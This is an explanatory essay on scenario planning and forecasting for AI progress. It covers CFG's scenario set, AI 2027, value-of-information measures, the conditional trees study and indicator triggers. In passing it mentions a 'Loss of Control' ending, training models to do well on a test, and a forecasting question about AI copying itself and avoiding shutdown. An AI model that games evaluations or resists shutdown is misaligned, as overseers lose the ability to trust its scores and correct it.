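Two drivers leave out most of what could matter for AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used nine in its scenario set *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). CFG first listed 25 parameters that could alter major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped a global economic crisis as too far "upstream", because a crisis would matter mainly by reducing developers' funding, and job losses as too far "downstream", because they would depend largely on what AI could do by itself.

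Each parameter is either true or false in a given future. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. "Powerful open-weight models" is true if the public can download a model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Other parameters cover reliable AI agents, guardrails against misuse, methods for keeping AI aligned with its developers' goals, the size of the top developer's lead, rivalry between the United States and China, and a binding international agreement.

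Nine true-or-false parameters have 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations. The team checked pairs and triplets of parameters and discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. One rule excluded an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in any world without automated AI R&D. The team reasoned that governments would not give AI such priority without very rapid gains. This rule removes 128 combinations, but it is disputable because two governments might start racing in order to be the first to automate research.

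The team grouped what remained into about ten scenarios and drafted them year by year. It showed the drafts to 20 experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, and their comments changed some of the scenarios. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but after the feedback it added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long stand-off. The final set has five storylines with two endings each.

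| Storyline | Endings | Yearly growth of the largest training run, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | 2.5x |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | 3x |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | 3.25x |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | 3.25x |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | 3.5x |

The growth of training compute slows over time in every storyline, fastest in Plateau. But training compute is a poor early indicator of which storyline is coming true, because after one year at the starting rates the largest run in Take-off is only 1.4 times the size of the largest in Plateau, and outsiders often have to estimate such figures. CFG also projected scores on RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tasks used in the AI 2027 model. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and CFG generally projects that it will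 rise by 0.05 to 0.1 a year where progress is gradual and by 0.2 to 0.25 where it is fast, which would produce a clear gap after two years.

A policymaker can use a set of scenarios like this to check whether a proposed law would still make sense in very different worlds, and to identify the events where the storylines diverge. But the number of scenarios of a given kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is. CFG left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small, not because it thought those worlds were unlikely. The true-or-false parameters also omit differences of degree, so a world where AI speeds up research by a factor of 2.9 counts as one without automated R&D.

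### AI 2027: one path in detail

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did nearly the reverse in *AI 2027*. They started without a particular ending in mind. They wrote an account of the months up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. In the first ending they finished, the AI race continues. They later wrote a more hopeful branch, with a slowdown, from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about how events might unfold) and comments from more than 100 people.

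The story includes many numbers. For example, a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4 required, while its rivals trail it by three to nine months. CFG wanted to cover a range of futures, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy. They hoped that concrete predictions would let people judge years later whose forecasts had been closer.

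Writing forward in this way forces the details to fit together. If OpenBrain has a certain number of chips in one chapter, the scenario has to explain how the company pays for more in the next. Readers can also begin checking the story within months. But as in any chain of conditions, each added detail makes the whole story less likely, so a miss on one detail is weak evidence about the scenario's main claims unless the scenario specifies which details those claims depend on. Planners also learn little from it about slower or more peaceful futures, apart from the slowdown ending.

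Kokotajlo (2019) had already called storytelling unpromising when used alone, in a review of forecasting research titled *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. He described storytelling as thinking through a detailed scenario, adjusting it until it seems plausible, and then giving it a probability based on how plausible it seems. The dates in AI 2027 also rested on separate supporting research, including the simulation that titotal later criticised.

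The two projects also influenced each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used AI 2027's projections of available computing power as an upper bound for most of its own. In both, the automation of AI research is the main route to very fast progress, but a planner should not treat this agreement as independent confirmation.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

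Schwartz advised planners not to attach probabilities to scenarios, because managers would then take only the likeliest one seriously. Many scenario planners also think there is no basis for calculating the odds of an unprecedented event. When *Foresight* reprinted Scoblic and Tetlock's article in 2021 with six commentaries, several commentators raised this objection. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) summarise it as a distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which perhaps they can't.

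Assigning probabilities to written scenarios is also technically difficult. Probabilities must add up to 100% across outcomes that do not overlap and that cover every possibility, and written scenarios rarely meet that condition. The chance that AI 2027 comes true exactly as written is practically zero. The chance of something like it may be substantial, depending on how closely events must match the scenario to count.

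But planners have limited budgets and need to know which futures to spend the most on. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of four scenarios that RAND published for China in 2050: Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. These cover nearly everything from rise to fall, so an American official who reads all four still does not know what to prepare for. When scenarios come without probabilities, readers also judge likelihood for themselves, often badly. For example, they may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, which cannot be right because the second includes the first.

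Suppose the ministry's planners put the chance that investment keeps growing at 60% and the chance that AI's help with research keeps growing at 40%. If the two drivers were independent, the planners could multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each of the four futures. But investors pay for results, so the planners might put the chance of growing investment at 90% if AI's help keeps growing and 40% if it levels off. The overall chance for investment is still 60%, since 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6, but the chance that both keep growing rises from 24% to 36%, and the chance that only AI's help keeps growing falls from 16% to 4%.

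| Future | Drivers independent | Drivers linked |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | 24% | 36% |
| Brute force | 36% | 24% |
| Thrift | 16% | 4% |
| Standstill | 24% | 36% |

The matrix gave all four futures equal space, but Surge is nine times as likely as Thrift once the planners allow for the link. They might still prepare for Thrift if it would do enough damage, but they need the probabilities to weigh that damage against the small chance of it happening.

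CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about every future and the decisions that could lead to it. But likelihoods would have given readers useful information. The median forecast on the platform Metaculus for the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same value CFG had assigned to Take-off, its fastest storyline. A reader who assumed the middle storylines were the most likely would have expected slower progress on this measure than the typical forecaster did.

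### Deriving forecasting questions from scenarios

As a compromise, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed that analysts write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would differ between the scenarios. Skilled forecasters would then estimate probabilities for those questions, so nobody would have to put one on a scenario such as "Triumphant China" in 2050. For example, signs of a triumphant China might include de facto Chinese control of Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea, by the end of 2020; economic growth above 10% in 2023; and a larger weekly audience in Africa for China's state broadcaster than for Voice of America.

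Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. For example, "Will I fall in love?" is too vague to pass, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" is specific enough.

American intelligence agencies had used a related method since at least the early 1960s, when they listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Soviet bloc. Scoblic and Tetlock warned that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere, and that people are bad at recognising which events matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting. Precise forecasting questions leave less room for wishful interpretation, and a varied set keeps one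 dramatic event from dominating. Forecasts also give earlier warning, since good forecasters might raise the chance of an island's seizure from 10% to 20% before the navy sees any ship move.

Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives an example from the pandemic. A company might have written one scenario in which life soon returned to normal and another in which the virus persisted for years. If forecasters doubted that anyone could distribute an effective vaccine by the following spring, the company should have planned for the second scenario.

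The proposal depends on choosing questions that separate the scenarios, and the question about China's growth probably would not have done so. China's economy had last grown by more than 10% in 2010, so "no" was the likely answer in all four scenarios and would hardly have changed their relative odds. The method also relies on short-term forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so somebody still has to judge what the answer to a question about next year implies for 2050.

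Others were already applying the idea to technology. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described Foretell, a pilot project that broke broad scenarios about technology and security into narrow questions for a crowd of forecasters. CSET acknowledged that a question precise enough to have a clear answer is usually too narrow to be the one policymakers care about.

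### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus published a fuller, five-step procedure, which they call integrated strategic forecasting. The ministry's example can illustrate the steps.

1. **Scoping.** Project managers agree with the people who will use the results on the topic, the objectives and the time limit. For the ministry, that is the demand for programmers up to 2032.
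2. **Decomposition based on scenarios.** Subject experts write the scenarios in the usual way. They break each one into drivers, the drivers into subdrivers, and the subdrivers into signals that someone could observe. They then turn the signals into questions with clear answers and keep those with the highest value of information, that is, those whose answers they expect to change a forecast most.
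3. **The forecasting map.** The team arranges the questions under their signals and drivers and decides which to ask first.
4. **Reintegration and tracking.** Forecasters answer the questions and give reasons, and the team feeds both back into the scenarios. When a question resolves in a surprising way or against a key assumption, the team re-examines the scenarios and the decomposition.
5. **Resolution and repetition.** The team briefs policymakers on the updated scenarios, on a schedule that fits their planning cycle, and begins again.

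For Thrift, one driver is AI's help with AI research. A subdriver is how quickly AI finds ways to train models with less compute, and a signal would be an old result reproduced with much less compute. The question might be: "By 31 December 2028, will Epoch AI list a model that scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the top-scoring 2027 model, and whose estimated training compute is at most a tenth of that model's?" A clairvoyant could answer this because it names the source, measure, threshold and date.

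The team can do the return journey by judgement or with some arithmetic. Suppose the planners think the answer would be "yes" with a 70% chance if AI's help with research keeps growing and a 20% chance if it levels off. They began by giving growing help 40%, so Bayes' rule raises it to 70% after a "yes" and lowers it to 20% after a "no". They do not have to wait for the answer. Their own estimates imply a 40% chance of "yes". If the forecasters later settle on 60%, then

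P(AI's help keeps growing) = 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

With the same link between the drivers as before, Surge rises from 36% to 45% and Standstill falls from 36% to 30%. This calculation assumes that whatever changed the forecasters' minds is relevant to the driver only through this question. It also relies on the planners' guesses of 70% and 20%. If those guesses are poor, accurate forecasts of the question will not make the scenario probabilities accurate.

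RAND has also published a broader case for the approach. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that intelligence analysts add forecasting to scenario planning and their other structured techniques without replacing any of them.

### What experiments have found

Tetlock tested scenarios on experts long before he proposed combining them with forecasts. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists on a country worked through detailed scenarios of its possible futures and judged how likely each outcome was. The outcomes did not overlap and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise they added up to more, as support theory would predict. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts who otherwise tended to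 forecast best, apparently because they found more of the scenarios plausible.

A planner can correct the total by rescaling. If the ministry's staff gave the four futures 50%, 40%, 40% and 30%, the sum would be 160%, and dividing each by 1.6 would give 31%, 25%, 25% and 19%. The rescaled probabilities may still be wrong, because the staff may have overestimated the probability of the most vivid future more than the others.

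A few years later, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, ran a large experiment comparing training in scenario thinking with training in probability. The project was competing in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to no training, scenario training or probability training, and had them work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them against probabilities that add up to more than one. The probability course taught them to look up how often similar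 events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

The team scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. In this version, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

Both courses made people more accurate, and probability training helped more than scenario training (*p* = 0.026). The table shows simple averages across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

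| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

In these averages, scenario training helped mostly in the first week, perhaps because imagining other outcomes matters most before much evidence has come in. Mellers and colleagues did not test that explanation. Probability training kept most of its advantage to the end.

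The ranking of the two courses is less secure than that result suggests. The project later reanalysed the first year using only the 384 people who had attempted more than 30 questions. Those with scenario training did 11% better than untrained forecasters and those with probability training did 10% better, but the difference between the two courses was not significant. The project merged the courses from the second year, and people who took the merged course outperformed untrained forecasters by 6% to 12% in each of the next three years. Nobody can tell from this how much the scenario part contributed.

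The experiment also tested something much narrower than scenario planning. The volunteers took a short course, then answered questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. They did not spend eight months building a set of futures for the 2030s, and no one used their scenarios to make a decision. Advocates value scenarios mainly for preparing people for surprises. A 2016 article from NAPA, the US National Academy of Public Administration, concedes that this kind of benefit is indirect and hard to measure.

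No one appears to have run a controlled trial of the combined method. Scoblic and Tetlock supported their proposal with results on forecasting alone, and RAND and Metaculus describe their procedure as exploratory. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on both forecasting and foresight, calls much of the literature immature.

Such a trial would be feasible. Researchers could give 40 planning teams the same scenarios, randomly choose half of them to receive regular forecasts on questions derived from those scenarios, and have all 40 revise their plans every six months. They could score the forecasts within a year or two, but they would have to wait until 2032 to see how many of the graduates had found work and judge which of the ministry's plans was better.

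## How to judge and choose an indicator

Scenario exercises produce more indicators than anyone can follow. The ministry's four futures came with eight, and a real planning team could easily list a hundred. Most would hardly change a forecast whichever way they turned out, so forecasters need a way to find the few that would change it substantially.

Intelligence analysts have a standard procedure for choosing indicators, which Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson set out in a handbook of analytic techniques. According to slides by Proactive Worldwide (2019), analysts brainstorm indicators for each scenario, rank them by observability, diagnosticity and timeliness, keep the best, and compare those with events. IrregularChat Wiki's *Indicators*, citing Beebe and Pherson, adds that indicators should be valid (they measure what analysts think they measure), reliable (they look the same to different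 observers) and stable (they keep their meaning over time).

AI forecasters also have to consider that developers can train a system to do well on a test without making it more capable in general. These requirements can be summarized as five criteria.

| Test | An indicator that passes | An indicator that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe it | Capital spending that listed companies report every quarter | The share of a company's research compute that goes on running AI for its own coding |
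| People will agree on whether it happened | A named organisation lists a model above a stated score by a stated date | "Major progress" in understanding how neural networks work |
| It comes early enough to act on | AI completes software projects that take a person several weeks | National productivity statistics rise |
| It is much likelier under one hypothesis than another | A leading developer cuts its research staff while buying more chips | A new model sets a record on some benchmark |
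| Developers can't easily produce it without the underlying ability | A high score on problems written after the model's training ended | A high place on a leaderboard that accepts specially tuned models |

An indicator can pass one test and fail another. Capital spending is easy to observe, but companies would probably keep spending for a while even if AI progress were about to stall.

Making an indicator resolvable often takes the most work. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned experts' ideas into forecasting questions. One expert's warning sign was the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The resulting question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such an AI existed, with a panel of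 experts to decide if he was unavailable. Anyone could check the answer, but the question was now partly about Carlsmith's opinion. The question writers also looked for ways a question could resolve "yes" when the event the expert had in mind hadn't happened, or "no" when it had, and adjusted thresholds that made either answer too certain.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and later models scored so close together in the high 80s that the test was barely useful for comparing them. When researchers hid one answer option, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. In 2025 Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and entered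 it on the LM Arena leaderboard, although it differed substantially from the version Meta released. An indicator that passes all five tests today may therefore fail one in two years.

### Likelihood ratios and scoring against every scenario

Diagnosticity is how well an observation separates one hypothesis from another. Its measure is the likelihood ratio, the chance of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. In the bridge example this ratio was three to one, and it tripled the mayor's odds:

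odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance should move to 67% after seeing a result that is three times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. A second result with the same ratio would move her to 86%, but only if the two results are independent given whether AGI arrives by 2035. Scores on two coding benchmarks usually aren't, because the same improvement raises both. If the second score adds no information beyond the first, she should stay at 67%.

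People tend to ask only how well an observation fits the hypothesis they have in mind. But new benchmark records are almost certain whether progress is fast or slow, so they are little evidence for either.

Analysts can avoid this mistake by scoring each indicator against every scenario. In *Study in Indications Methodology*, a declassified CIA study, Ramsey and Boerner asked five people familiar with warning intelligence to rate each of 28 indicators against all seven hypotheses, from +2 (strong evidence for the hypothesis) to −2 (strong evidence against it). The five agreed closely, though that does not show they were right.

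Written scores also make errors easier to catch. Ramsey and Boerner linked a stand-down of tactical air forces to limited war, in which such forces would probably fight. A reader of *Study in Indications Methodology* pointed out in a letter that the judges had scored the stand-down as evidence against all three hypotheses in question.

Probabilities are more useful than scores because analysts can use them directly in Bayes' rule. For each of their four futures, the ministry's planners might estimate the chance of seeing each of these events by the end of 2028.

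| Event | Surge | Brute force | Thrift | Standstill | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on a leading benchmark | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Developers cancel several large data centres | 10% | 10% | 60% | 70% | 7 |
| A developer matches its best 2027 model with a tenth of the compute | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |

The planners can drop the first event, however impressive the record. The other two are useful together because each bears on a different driver.

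Thrift is the only future in which both events are likely. The planners gave it a probability of 4% after allowing for the link between the drivers. If both events happen, Thrift rises only to 17%, while Standstill rises from 36% to 52%. The updated figures assume that the two events are independent within each future. Thrift started so low that even good evidence leaves it unlikely. A planner who picked the future that best fits the news would prepare for Thrift, although Standstill is about three times as likely.

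### Value of information

A highly diagnostic event may be so unlikely that watching for it is a waste of time. Value of information accounts for both how diagnostic an event is and how likely it is. It measures how much learning the answer to a question should change a forecast, averaged over the possible answers.

The forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance is considering two events that could happen by the end of 2028. The first has a 30% chance and would raise her forecast to 70%. The second has a 2% chance and would raise it to 95%.

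Her forecast must also fall if an event doesn't happen, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 40%. If the first event doesn't happen, her forecast falls to (0.40 − 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.70, or about 27%. So it has a 30% chance of rising 30 points and a 70% chance of falling about 13 points, for an average movement of 18 points. If the second event doesn't happen, her forecast falls only to about 39%, and the average movement is 2 points.

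| | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 30% | 2% |
| Forecast if it happens | 70% | 95% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 27% | 39% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| Average movement | 18 points | 2 points |
| Share of the maximum value of information | 12% | 2% |

The first event is the better indicator to follow, even though the second is eight times as diagnostic when it happens. Much of the first event's value comes from the more likely outcome, in which it doesn't happen and the forecast drops by 13 points.

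The same averaging limits how often a forecast can rise sharply. Someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 5% chance can't also think she has more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise her forecast to 50%, because then her forecast should already be above 5%.

The last row of the table uses the Forecasting Research Institute's measure. Call the milestone U, for "ultimate question", and the event C, for "crux". The institute measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are:

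KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Value of information is the average of this distance over the two answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

A perfect indicator would reveal for certain whether U will happen. Its value is the forecaster's whole uncertainty about U:

maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

With logarithms to base 2, the first event is worth 0.116 bits out of a possible 0.971, or 12%, and the second is worth 0.020 bits, or 2%. The first is about six times as valuable by this measure, compared with eight times by average movement, because this measure gives more weight to large changes near certainty. Dividing by the maximum also lets us compare people who start with different probabilities. Someone who is already almost sure has little left to learn, so even an excellent indicator would have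 a low raw score.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses mutual information instead, which measures how far two events are from being independent:

I(U; C) = sum of P(u, c) × log[P(u, c) / (P(u) × P(c))]

The sum covers the four combinations of U happening or not and C happening or not. If the two events are independent, each joint probability P(u, c) equals P(u) × P(c), every logarithm is zero, and C is worthless as an indicator. Replacing P(u, c) with P(c) × P(u given c) cancels P(c) inside the logarithm and leaves the institute's formula, so for consistent forecasts the two give the same number. (The post's code uses logarithms to base 10, although its notes promise bits, so it would give the first event 0.035.)

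McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters for P(U), P(C) and P(U given C), calculated P(U given not C) from those answers, and had them revise contradictory answers. The mutual-information version also asks for P(U given not C) directly and accepts contradictions. If thinking about C changes someone's forecast of U, the post treats that change as a sign that C is informative.

Neither formula accounts for how early the answer comes or the resources needed to find it. Both also rely on the forecaster's own beliefs, so they measure how much she expects to learn, which may differ from how much she should expect to learn.

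### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether careful interviews would produce more informative questions than the ones already on forecasting platforms. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000, by 2100.

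Each interviewee first gave a probability for extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The events had to be informative about extinction but did not have to cause it. The interviewee chose the best one and repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. This gave a "conditional tree", a chain of events in which each changes the probability of what follows. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

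Question writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, and eight forecasters spent about a minute rating each one. The study calls all eight superforecasters, although one lacked the official title. The team made a shortlist using their ratings and those of colleagues standing in for experts. The eight forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The study compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets, and nine of the 13 beat all ten platform questions.

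| Question | Origin | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and experts see no effective response | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet or housing | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
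| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |
| By 2030, AI independently buys over $1 million of goods and services a year | Interviews | 0.02% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as those from the platforms (*p* = .025). Among later questions, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .10).

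These results come from very few people. The 3.55% for the second question depends largely on one forecaster, for whom it scored 25% of the maximum. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5%. For every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer, and no difference between individual questions was significant.

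The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most had passed a filter based partly on the same forecasters' ratings, whereas the team picked the platform questions for their popularity. To check the filter, the team included two interview questions drawn at random from those with poor early ratings. They scored 0.26% and 0.02%, below the two best platform questions. The nine-fold advantage therefore reflects interviewing, writing and filtering together, and anyone who skips the filter should expect a smaller advantage. Platform users mostly choose questions that interest them, so a deliberate search for informative questions ought to do better.

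Eleven experts who were more worried about AI rated some of the same questions, with four to six answers for each. Questions resolving in 2040 or later averaged 5.9% of the maximum, against 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 (*p* = .043). If that difference is real, forecasters who insist on early indicators will have to use less informative ones. An indicator's value also depends heavily on who is using it, since human-machine parity by 2040 scored 4.19% with the experts, much higher than with the superforecasters.

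Indicators can also overlap, so their separate values can't simply be added together. The team asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four dangerous events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

None of these rankings carry over directly to timeline forecasts, because the outcome was extinction, not a date. For example, the parity question scored 0.14% as an indicator of extinction, but it would score close to 100% for a forecast of AGI by 2040, since it describes almost the same event. It would then fail the test of earliness. *The promise of conditional forecasting* rules out questions that overlap with the ultimate question in this way.

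Timeline forecasters could still use the method. It takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 questions to write, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend fewer questions per interview and some help from language models. There is slight evidence that language models could help. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes an exercise at a 2023 forecasting conference in which half the room wrote questions that would help predict outcomes such as the share of marriages in 2050 that will be same-sex. The other half rated these questions and others from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which, and on average found the model's more informative.

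In August 2024 the institute opened its ultimate question and four of the indicators to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Forecasters there can also say how each indicator would change their answer to the ultimate question. Many of the study's near-term questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can check whether people change their forecasts by as much as they said they would.

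### Indicators that would settle a disagreement

An indicator can be informative for two people without reducing their disagreement. If both raise their forecasts by the same amount, they remain as far apart as before. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore has a second measure, "value of discrimination", which is the size of a disagreement today minus its expected size once the indicator's outcome is known.

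In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used such measures in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

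One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, and a "no" would reassure the concerned group. Even so, the institute expects one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

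Near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Another capability milestone would do little to resolve this disagreement.

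The same milestones might well matter more in a dispute about when AGI will arrive. The finding is a reason to check an indicator against the specific disagreement it is meant to settle. No single question closed much of the gap, which is unsurprising because, as the institute notes, people who knew of such a question would probably already disagree less. The two studies are not independent, because all eight superforecasters who rated the conditional trees questions had taken part in this project, and the eleven experts who rated some of those questions came from its list of candidates.

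### Canaries

Another way to choose indicators is to work out what has to happen before the forecast event. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argue that surveys of AI experts collect dates without revealing what would change the experts' minds, and that projects tracking AI progress don't systematically identify which measures matter most. They propose looking for "canaries", early warning signs named after the birds that alerted coal miners to bad air.

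In Cremer and Whittlestone's method, experts list the milestones on the way to an event, map how they depend on one another, and pick out those that many others depend on. One example they give is training methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. These methods arguably made rapid progress possible in image recognition, translation and speech recognition all at once. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes the same combination of interviews and joint mapping.

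A simplified map for automating office work might have six milestones. One is AI that remembers what it learned last month, which three later milestones require: running long projects, learning a job from colleagues and managing a client's account. Another is AI that reads handwriting reliably, which only the sixth milestone, processing old paper records, requires. Memory is the canary here because a forecaster could learn little about the rest of the map from progress on handwriting.

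A causal map can reveal indicators that nobody would find by extending trends. But the map is itself a forecast, and AI may reach a later milestone by another route. In the ten-step chain, a good algorithm can make up for scarce chips, and a system with no lasting memory might run a long project by keeping good notes. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. Its third step counts connections but doesn't use probabilities, so a milestone that everyone expects next year would qualify as a canary even though reaching it would hardly change anyone's forecast. A sensible next step would be to ask experts for conditional probabilities on the few canaries the map produces.

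### From indicators to triggers

To turn an indicator into a trigger, planners have to choose a threshold that leaves them enough time to respond. If the ministry needs 18 months to change its degree places, and wants to finish before AI can complete software tasks that take one working month (167 hours), it has to start while AI's time horizon is still much shorter. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in 18 months, so the trigger should be about 7 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the ministry can wait until the horizon reaches about 28 hours.

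The threshold also determines how many false alarms the ministry gets. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrate this in *False Dichotomy Alert* with hypothetical curves based roughly on forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters using a threshold low enough to catch 50% of real events would also raise the alarm in 16% of the cases where nothing happens. Catching 84% of events would mean false alarms in 50% of those cases, and catching 99% would mean false alarms in 90%.

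The best of these settings depends on how harmful a missed event is compared with a false alarm. The table shows the average total harm for three levels of harm from a missed event, assuming a 40% chance that the event happens and setting the harm from a false alarm at 1.

| Setting | Missed event costs 1 | Missed event costs 3 | Missed event costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 50%, false alarms 16% | **0.30** | 0.70 | 2.10 |
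| Middle: catches 84%, false alarms 50% | 0.36 | **0.49** | 0.94 |
| Loose: catches 99%, false alarms 90% | 0.54 | 0.55 | **0.58** |

Three agencies with the same evidence could therefore reasonably choose three different triggers. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that forecasters should supply accurate probabilities and policymakers should decide when to sound the alarm, because that decision is a judgement about values. Accuracy still matters, since the lowest loss in the middle column rises from 0.49 to 0.59 with ordinary forecasters' error rates. These curves describe events with a 10% to 90% chance, and nobody has shown that they hold for much rarer ones.

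Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND has two triggers. The first, AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, comes close to passing the five tests once someone specifies the projects and how often AI must succeed. The second, AI substantially automating over half of AI research, is probably more diagnostic but much harder to check. "Substantially automated" is vague, there is no agreed way to count research, and AI companies hold most of the data. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop standard measures now so they could share them with regulators later.

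The review also grades common signals by how robust they are.

| Grade | Signals |
|---|---|
| High | Growth in training compute; capital investment; the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates |
| Medium | Whether models keep improving predictably with more compute and data |
| Low | Specific dates for AGI; forecasts of economic impact |

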